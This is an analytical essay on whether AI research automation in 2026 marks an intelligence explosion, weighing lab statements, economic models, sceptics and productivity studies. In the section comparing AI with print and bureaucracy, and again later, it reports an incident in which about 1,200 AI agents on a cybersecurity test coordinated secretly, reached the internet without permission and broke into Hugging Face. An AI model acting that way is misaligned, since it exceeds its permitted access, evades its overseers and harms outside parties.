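In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later passed 1,200. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They added that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but that there was a real risk that capabilities would grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the United States government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing the field.

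The signers did not claim that a revolution had happened, or even ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not all agree. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. The number of signatures therefore indicates support for a cautious request rather than agreement on a forecast.

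In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He was giving a rough date for a change in the pace of progress. His January essay, quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, had instead described "a smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities that continued while the public's mood changed.

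Epoch's index offers a rough check. If progress had doubled in speed at the start of June, the best score in early September should have been nearly 4 points above the old trend of 15 points a year, but GPT-6 Astra scored less than one point above that trend. Amodei may have been thinking of models that only company staff could use, which are usually ahead of released ones, but nobody outside the company could have confirmed the speedup he described from that index.

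About two weeks after his essay, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) published a more careful statement. The twenty-two authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, they considered whether AI might soon compress years of its own progress into months or less. They called this "a qualitative shift from the rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years. They thought the gains from automated research had not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

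Two founders of the same company described the same year rather differently within a month of each other. Both can be right if AI research has sped up but its results don't yet speed up further research enough to keep the pace rising.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that those machines could do the same. In 2026, people running large AI companies began to treat this as a practical problem for the next few years.

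### How AI research could speed itself up

A leading AI company employs at most a few thousand researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems could match the best of them at roughly today's running costs, one company's computers could do the work of at least several million researchers. Those systems would then develop better and cheaper successors, which would increase the workforce further.

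Whether this speeds up without limit depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists of AI measure this with a number, r, usually defined as the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, that doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, and that the latest doubling of total effort took a year. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If r is 1, there are now twice as many researchers, so it also takes a year. If r is 1.5, there are 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as many, so it takes 2/2.8, or about 0.7, years. If r is 0.7, there are only about 1.6 times as many, so it takes about 1.2 years.

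Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, as in Kremer's theory of population, but with copies of an AI system taking the place of extra children. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three branches of AI research. At 1.2, each doubling would take 87 percent as long as the last, and at 1.9 only 54 percent. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half if r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed it.

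The paper acknowledges that much could prevent an explosion through better software alone. The estimates of r rest on little data and a simplified model. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence available suggests that such an explosion is impossible, but nobody knows whether they must. Training one large model can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how far better methods could shorten that. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate.

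The last of these obstacles is easy to underestimate. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Suppose this work had taken 26 percent of the total time, and that the tasks must be done one after another. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 74 percent would take as long as before, so research and development would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If AI did 90 percent of the work, the limit would be 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent it would be 100 times. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest.

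The futurist Ramez Naam is sceptical about an intelligence explosion, though not about AI. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His view is useful because he concedes that AI is already helping to improve itself, that he expects it to progress faster than almost any other technology, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. He and Chan and colleagues disagree about a quantity that neither can measure properly. AI companies could help to settle the disagreement by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research.

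### Knowledge and interest

Insiders can see models that nobody else has used, but they also have much to gain from being believed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Anthropic had submitted confidential draft paperwork for a possible share sale. A company that says its products are improving dangerously fast is also telling investors that they are improving fast. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh makes the same complaint about a one-sentence statement from 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI experts signed it, many of them senior managers. Haigh calls this "critihype", a word he takes from the scholar Lee Vinsel for criticism that makes its target seem more powerful.

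A request to slow down would be more convincing if the people making it stood to lose something by it. Amodei wrote that the coordinated pacing he proposed would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the language of the employees' statement. None of this shows that the signers were insincere, but it does mean that the statement was not simply a protest by employees against their employers.

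There are still reasons not to discount everything they say. Hinton has left Google, and several of his co-authors on the September paper work at universities. Some people with no AI model to sell are more alarmed than Amodei. In November, Amodei (2026) still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible.

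A better reason for caution is that the three statements are not independent. Pachocki, Clark and the computer scientist Dawn Song signed both the July statement and the September paper. Amodei signed the July statement and used its title for his essay. The signatories read the same measurements and talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

In a personal comment under the July statement, Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google who had spent three years testing what AI can do, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan had been surprised every few months, however often she revised her predictions. These informal comments seem sincere, but steady growth can also surprise people repeatedly. For example, the length of task that AI can handle might double at equal intervals, from one hour to two, four, eight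 and sixteen. Someone who expects each gain to match the last will predict three hours and see four, then predict six and see eight, then predict twelve and see sixteen. Each result is a third higher than expected, although the growth rate never changed. Repeated surprise therefore shows that the forecasts were too low, but not that the growth rate rose.

### Sceptics and forecasters

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that people had been promising for a quarter of a century to solve the problem next year with a little more data. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* pairs his lecture with a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who thought the company was "70 to 80%" of the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals people at almost any intellectual task.

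Marcus argued that large language models imitate understanding without having it, and that the gains from more data and computing power had already begun to fade. The first claim is about what these models are, so no growth rate can refute it. The second is about speed, and later evidence counts against it, since the rise in Epoch's index had not slowed by September 2026. Marcus could reply that developers had changed their methods, so the gains did not come from scale alone. That would defend his point about scaling, but not the expectation that progress would soon slow.

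Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for computing with Hinton and Bengio, did not join them in the September paper. He thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported that month in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company developing a different kind of system, so he too has a commercial interest, but on the opposite side.

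People who make forecasts for researchers to score fall between these camps. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI did arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median among "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, was 2047. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent, half of 80 percent, whereas Brockman expected AGI within a couple of years.

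Part of that gap comes from differences in definition. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, but his definition would have included an AI agent that made a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. A predicted date means little unless the forecaster specifies what should happen by then. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute also warned that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

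By November some commentators were splitting the argument into parts. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, pointed out that each of the usual claims about superintelligence combines a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go, so a reader can accept the direction and doubt the speed. The economist Noah Smith, who had published Naam's calculation, doubted in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the explosion was the right thing to argue about. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without one. On that view a change in kind is coming either way, and the dispute is about whether it will come suddenly or gradually.

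### Earlier booms

Haigh's history gives outsiders a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade. In the 1980s companies sold "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from specialists, and the industry flourished briefly, then shrank. The most ambitious project of that decade, Cyc, aimed to write down common sense for computers piece by piece, but Haigh thinks it mainly showed the limits of the approach. Programs that did well on small laboratory problems kept failing on large practical ones.

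If insiders announced a revolution in every boom, then an announcement alone is very weak evidence of one. But their mistakes were often about dates. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took thirty-nine years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997. Haigh observes, however, that the winning techniques had little use outside chess.

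James Secord remarks that the founders cast themselves as revolutionaries on Kuhn's model. Natural philosophers in the seventeenth century had no theory of scientific revolutions to follow. A researcher who has read Kuhn and describes a revolution in his own field may be reporting what happened or fitting it to Kuhn's pattern.

Haigh distrusts nearly everything the participants say about AI, but he does describe a change in kind this time. In the 2010s, he writes, the surprises began to come "on the upside", as neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another. In Communications of the ACM, he compares the current era of AI with the earlier one. Both were heavily hyped, both needed the fastest computers, and in both "artificial intelligence" was a label for an arbitrary collection of techniques. But the earlier researchers were mostly academics with government money,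 who wrote explicit rules for programs that rarely left the laboratory. Their successors mostly work for companies with investors' money, and train networks on masses of data for products that huge numbers of people use.

His view of the current models is less reliable. He called them "engines of bullshit", partly because an early ChatGPT failed when he changed a few words of a famous probability puzzle about a car and two goats, but that failure is poor evidence about the models of 2026.

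### Print, bureaucracy and calculation

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Farrell, the psychologist Gopnik and two colleagues compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that thinking of the models mainly as intelligent agents is a mistake. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and loses most of the detail. A large model condenses an enormous body of text in a similar way, and lets people rearrange it, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery prose. Print and bureaucracy helped to transform the societies that adopted them, so the comparison isn't meant to make AI sound harmless.

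Their comparison leaves out systems that pursue goals in the world, which in March 2025 they considered very far from human abilities. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had already argued in *Nexus* (2024) that AI differs from earlier information technology because it can make decisions and produce ideas by itself. This objection weakens the comparison with print more than the one with bureaucracy, since an office can also carry out a policy that no single official would have chosen.

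In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli traces AI back to organised calculation, arguing that machines have copied the way people divide up mental work more than they have copied the brain. One of his examples is Charles Babbage's Difference Engine of the 1820s. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony had produced huge mathematical tables for the French government by dividing the work among three groups. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group prepared the starting numbers, and dozens of less skilled workers only added and subtracted. Babbage designed his machine to replace the third group.

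A table of squares shows why addition was enough. As in Galileo's rule, the gaps between successive squares are the odd numbers, so each gap is 2 more than the last. A worker can therefore find the square after 16 without multiplying or knowing what a square is. The gap between 9 and 16 is 7, so the worker adds 2 to 7 to get the next gap, 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25.

But somebody had to work out that procedure first. Nobody has written out the steps for recognising a face, yet a neural network can learn to do it from examples. Pasquinelli could reply that people took and labelled the photographs, so the machine still depends on their labour, much as Farrell and colleagues say that a chatbot depends on millions of earlier writers. This is a good answer for the models of a few years ago, but a weaker one for models that now learn mathematics and programming partly by generating their own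 attempts and checking which ones succeed. People still set the problems and build the checks, but the successful attempts are not a summary of anything people wrote.

### Evolution, or everything at once

*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, published in September 2025 by the Washington think tank ITIF, presents AI as the latest result of ninety years of steady progress in computing. The mathematics of neural networks goes back to the 1940s, and machine learning to the 1950s. ITIF argues that useful systems appeared recently because data, processing power and storage had become plentiful, not because of a fundamental breakthrough. It concludes that because AI is developing gradually, the rules governing it need only change gradually.

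The dates are right, but they don't support the conclusion. As with Basalla's machines, a long ancestry doesn't limit how large the effects can be. ITIF's list of causes even fits Levinthal's account of wireless, since plentiful data and computing power gave an old technique new resources. The essay's prediction that the world will never agree on a single moment when AGI arrived is more persuasive, since Huang and Brockman already disagree about whether it has.

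In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025), an engineer by training, does not choose between revolution and gradual change. He compares AI to nuclear weapons for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for its place in the history of computing. He thinks people have adopted AI faster than any of these, and that developers revise it faster. But he finds "no examples of true singularities" in history, only rapid changes that institutions eventually absorbed.

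His list of shocks that institutions absorbed includes the aftermath of Columbus's voyages, which he says took place within "evolving state and market dynamics". That describes Spain fairly well, but in the Americas disease and conquest killed most of the people and destroyed the Aztec and Inca states. Whether institutions absorb a change depends on whose institutions one considers, and histories tend to be written from the perspective of those that survive.

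Makrehchi's five tests for a change of regime are more useful, because they can go either way. He would take it as a sign of discontinuity if:

- simple trends stopped predicting performance
- systems materially improved themselves without human oversight
- harms grew faster than anyone could police them
- computing power, energy and data stopped being limits
- work, schools and law were overwhelmed within months instead of adapting over years

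By the autumn of 2026 Epoch's trend still predicted the best models' scores, and computing power still mattered. Humans still supervised AI research, though they closely supervised less of it than in the spring. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI is not easy to police, but one incident cannot show that harm is growing faster than the ability to control it. The fifth test depends on how quickly firms, schools and courts put AI to use, and the people who build it are not especially well placed to judge that.

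## AI in use: adoption, output and research

Test scores measure what AI systems can do in a trial. Measuring whether AI has changed what people produce requires looking at firms, the products that reach customers, and national output. A machine can differ sharply from earlier ones and still change all three slowly, as Watt's engine did. By 2026 most people on both sides of the argument agreed that the models were improving fast, but they disagreed about how long better models take to have large effects and whether AI research can avoid that delay.

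### The normal-technology thesis

The best-known argument for a long delay is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. They predict that AI will transform the economy and society, but over decades. They call AI "normal" because they expect people and institutions to keep deciding what to do with it, at roughly the pace they have managed before. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

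The argument of *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating several stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Some people start to use the products, and later organisations change their jobs, rules and habits to suit them. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives individuals making simple apps with AI as an example of early use, and extreme personalisation as an example of the later adaptation.

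Each stage has its own obstacles. A model that is usually right may make a poor product if nobody can tell when it is wrong. A hospital that buys a good product still has to train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. Suppose a new method takes one year to develop, the product two, adoption five and reorganisation fifteen, for a total of 23 years. If AI could develop the method instantly, the total would fall only to 22. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) explained why he was not very worried about AI that improves itself.

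He also told that audience that the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". The framework therefore can't be used to predict that no discontinuity will come. It describes what to expect if AI resembles earlier technologies, and critics doubt that it does. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscle, people could turn to work that needed brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines took over that too. This objection is about the kind of change and could be right even if the change took decades, so it does not refute the claim about speed.

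Narayanan and Kapoor complain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They found it strange that one product would change anyone's view of where AI was going. Their thesis is mainly about what happens after a model exists, so they are right that a weak model does little to support it, and a very strong model does equally little to refute it.

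### The electric motor

The classic case of such a delay is the electrification of American factories. In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that so much new technology, especially in electronics, had raised measured productivity so little. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) compared the computer with the dynamo, which generates electric current.

Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines within a few years. Yet by 1900, motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

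In the old steam-powered factories, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who bought electric motors kept much of this arrangement and used each motor to turn a shorter shaft for a group of machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the later switch to a separate motor for each machine. The switch saved some energy, but the larger gain was that a factory could produce more with the same workers and equipment.

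With a motor on every machine, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. They could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts, and they could stop one department for repairs while the others kept running. But all this required a new factory, and the old one usually still worked. If factories last forty years and owners replace them only when they wear out, they replace one in forty each year and take twenty years to replace half, even if every owner knows the new design is better.

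David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured productivity growth in American manufacturing as factories adopted electricity. Output relative to the labour and capital used grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 percent in the same decade. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 broad groups of industries.

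Productivity growth rose sharply, which David and Wright call a discontinuity. At 1 percent a year, productivity would have risen by about 10 percent in a decade, but by one estimate it rose by 76 percent. The electric motor is therefore a poor example of gradual change, even though its effect on productivity was long delayed. Someone looking at the figures in 1915 could reasonably have concluded that electricity would never do much for productivity.

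Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. Power became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional stations replaced factories' own generators. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a new reason to get more out of each worker. Without these changes the delay might have been even longer, so the forty years between the first power stations and the surge are not a guide to how long other technologies will take. AI also differs from electricity in that it reaches users through computers they already own. The need to reorganise work is the part of the comparison that may still hold.

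### AI 2027 and the missing delay

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known argument that AI could avoid most of this waiting. Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three others wrote it as a story about an imaginary company that uses AI mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2027 the company's AI systems become better at programming than the best human programmers. Each generation of systems helps to build a better one, and by the end of the year AI far exceeds people at almost everything.

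In this story, the company that makes the technology is also its most important user. Its product improves the research that produces the next product, so the company does not need to persuade hospitals to buy anything or wait for factories to wear out. By the time most firms have reorganised around one model, a far more capable one exists. The story also contradicts the calculation that faster research saves only one year of 23, because in it later systems design the products, train the staff and plan the reorganisation, which shortens every stage.

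Some delays would still be hard to avoid, since the new systems need chips, electricity and permission to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But a research company faces fewer such obstacles than a hospital, and if the feedback inside it is strong enough, slower change elsewhere would not stop it.

The dates in *AI 2027* have since been revised more than once, in both directions. At the end of 2025, a new version of the forecasting model put the full automation of coding several years later than before, mainly because it included a smaller speedup from AI while people were still doing part of the research. That is a large concession, though it leaves the basic argument intact. Part of the dispute now depends on how much faster a partly automated team works, which people can measure.

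### One firm's attempt to double its output

Software is the obvious place to look for AI's effects, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools keep detailed records. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before anyone merges it into the product.

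*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. They estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers gained about 12 percent when they first adopted the tools, and most of the rest came as they used them more. There was very little change at the date of the announcement.

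The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues reply that these methods attribute gains from longer use of AI to the passage of time. That is plausible, but they would have to give the same explanation if the gains had another cause. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, because it set no limit on how much its developers spent on AI.

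The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI tools reviewed 84 percent, up from 19 percent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but this is a crude measure of quality, and some faults take years to appear.

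Adoption raised output by 44 percent in collections of code that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the gap. Still, the gap looks much like the one between a new factory and an old one built around a shaft.

### From code to products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did next.

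AI coding tools came in three generations. The earliest suggested code as a person typed, the next wrote and edited code alongside the person, and the latest could complete a task unsupervised. Commits, the small sets of changes that programmers save as they work, rose by 40 percent with the earliest tools, by 140 percent once developers added the next generation, and by 180 percent with all three.

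The gains shrank at every step towards a finished product. With all three generations, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects but released only 1.3 times as many versions of their software.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by the work that people still have to do after the AI has finished. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the AI's contribution is X, human effort is H, and both have equal weight, then output is

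Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

When X and H both equal 1, Y is also 1. If H stays the same, doubling X raises Y to 1.21, multiplying X by ten raises it only to 1.26, and no further increase in AI output can raise it noticeably above that. The equal weights are only illustrative, but any weights would give a limit of this kind. The limit would move if AI took over more of the reviewing and releasing, as it had begun to do at the company He and colleagues studied.

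Counting releases may understate the gain, because one release can contain more than another. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four app marketplaces. New apps increased sharply on two of them and slightly on a third. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share had almost no users. This is weaker evidence than the GitHub results, because people have limited time for apps and might value a better one without using it longer. It also leaves out the software that firms write for themselves.

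Another study shows that the amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of output. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI was writing 29 percent of the Python functions in the United States. Yet according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, they put the productivity gain by the end of 2024 at only 3.6 percent. Less experienced programmers used AI for more of their code but hardly gained from it.

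These figures come from different years, and the tools have improved a great deal. In a trial in early 2025, AI slowed experienced open-source programmers by 19 percent. By 2026, almost every large study of programmers showed them producing more code with AI. That is a substantial change in a short time, but so far it is clearest in the early stages of software development, such as writing code, and less clear in the products that reach customers.

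### Adoption and the national figures

Outside software, AI adoption has been gradual. The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to United States Census Bureau survey figures reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. New techniques often spread faster as they approach the halfway mark, however, and if the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing by the same percentage each month, it would take about three and a half years.

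Electricity took roughly two decades to go from supplying less than 5 percent of the power in American factories to supplying half. AI is spreading faster, though its adoption is measured differently. The electricity figures measure the share of power that electric motors supplied, whereas a firm counts as an AI user even if it uses AI for only a few letters a week.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers.

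A gain of 1.4 percent over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year, about twice what Crafts estimates steam added to the annual growth of output per worker between 1830 and 1860. If it lasted, it would be a real increase in productivity growth. But these are managers' guesses about their own firms. Factory owners asked about electricity in 1910 would probably have given low numbers too.

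National statistics are even less likely to reveal an early change, because a fast-growing industry has little effect on the total while it is small. The growth of cotton at first hardly showed in Britain's total for this reason. If software development makes up 2 percent of an economy and AI raises its output by 30 percent over three years, this would add only about 0.2 percentage points a year to national growth. Cunningham and colleagues write that AI's measured contribution to national output remains small compared with its measured capabilities. One would expect this early in a slow transition, but also just before a fast one, because the AI companies themselves are too small a part of the economy to move the total.

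### AI in AI research

The stronger evidence for or against *AI 2027* has to come from inside those companies, so it is harder to check. Anthropic's automation index, the source of the 26 percent figure for August 2026, relied on ratings by the company's own models. Anthropic said it had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

Both findings can be true, because the work people still do limits the overall speed. The second is more persuasive because a company with an interest in appearing to be ahead had little reason to invent it.

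Other company figures need similar care. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, lines of code rose more than any other measure, increasing seventeenfold while releases rose only 30 percent. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for writing code had grown a hundredfold in six months. That suggests its researchers find the tools useful, but if the share started very small, it may still be small.

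Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback was strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the company added no more researchers or chips. Using Epoch's index to measure capability, they estimated that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They also estimated that research and algorithms have been improving at about the same rate, both roughly tripling each year. If so, each doubling in efficiency must at least double research productivity, or the process slows down. A gain of 4.5 points would do this if each point raised research productivity by about 15 percent.

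One estimate of the actual figure starts from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, 4.5 points raise research productivity by only about 47 percent, so without more people or chips the next doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

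The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point over the same range. If the fourfold figure is too high, the true feedback would be even weaker, which would strengthen the conclusion.

The averaging is a more serious problem. Suppose the first 12 of the 16 points raised productivity by 5 percent each, and the last four by 22 percent each. The total gain would still be fourfold and the average 9 percent, but the feedback would already be well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their calculation is good evidence that the feedback was too weak over the period as a whole, but it is much less informative about the last few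 months.

The pace of progress alone does not show whether AI self-improvement has become self-amplifying either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same feedback and concludes that it can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates. Progress can also be very fast without self-amplification, for instance because a company has better researchers. In the same model, several companies that learn from one another can form a self-amplifying system even if none of them would be one alone. Anthropic could therefore measure its own feedback correctly and still miss self-amplification across the industry.

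An acceleration might also be short or narrow. If a program already runs at half the highest possible speed, AI can at most double its speed, and no further gains are possible after that. AI might also become extremely good at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at work where nobody can easily say what a good answer is. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration like this more likely in the near term than a general one. It would be a break in capability, but its effect on the economy would be limited, at least at first.

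### Christiano's test

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a definition of a gradual transition based on world economic output. The transition is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast.

World output grows by about 3 percent a year and takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19 percent a year. Even during China's fastest decades of growth, its output took about seven years to double. The transition that Christiano calls slow would therefore be far more sudden than the Industrial Revolution. The figures for 2026 show no sign that either the slow or the fast transition has begun.

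The test depends on the order of events, so it can give different results for two transitions that would seem much the same to most people living through them. Suppose the world economy grows by 10, 15, 20 and 40 percent in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth. By the end of the fourth year it is 2.13 times its original size, so the transition counts as slow. If the first two figures are 3 and 10 percent instead, output reaches only 1.90 times its original size before the year in which it doubles, and the transition counts as fast.

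Christiano expected the slow version. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can double world output in a year, somebody will build a slightly worse one that can still raise growth enormously. This is reasonable as a claim about capability, and the steady rise in Epoch's index supports it. But his argument also requires people to use the slightly worse system before the better one arrives.

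The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe imply that if firms need ten years to reorganise around a model and a much better one appears every year, most models will be obsolete before they affect world output. Growth might stay near 3 percent for a long time and then rise very quickly, once AI can do the reorganising itself or enough firms have finished it. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its pull requests, and three new generations of the models its developers used came out in that time.
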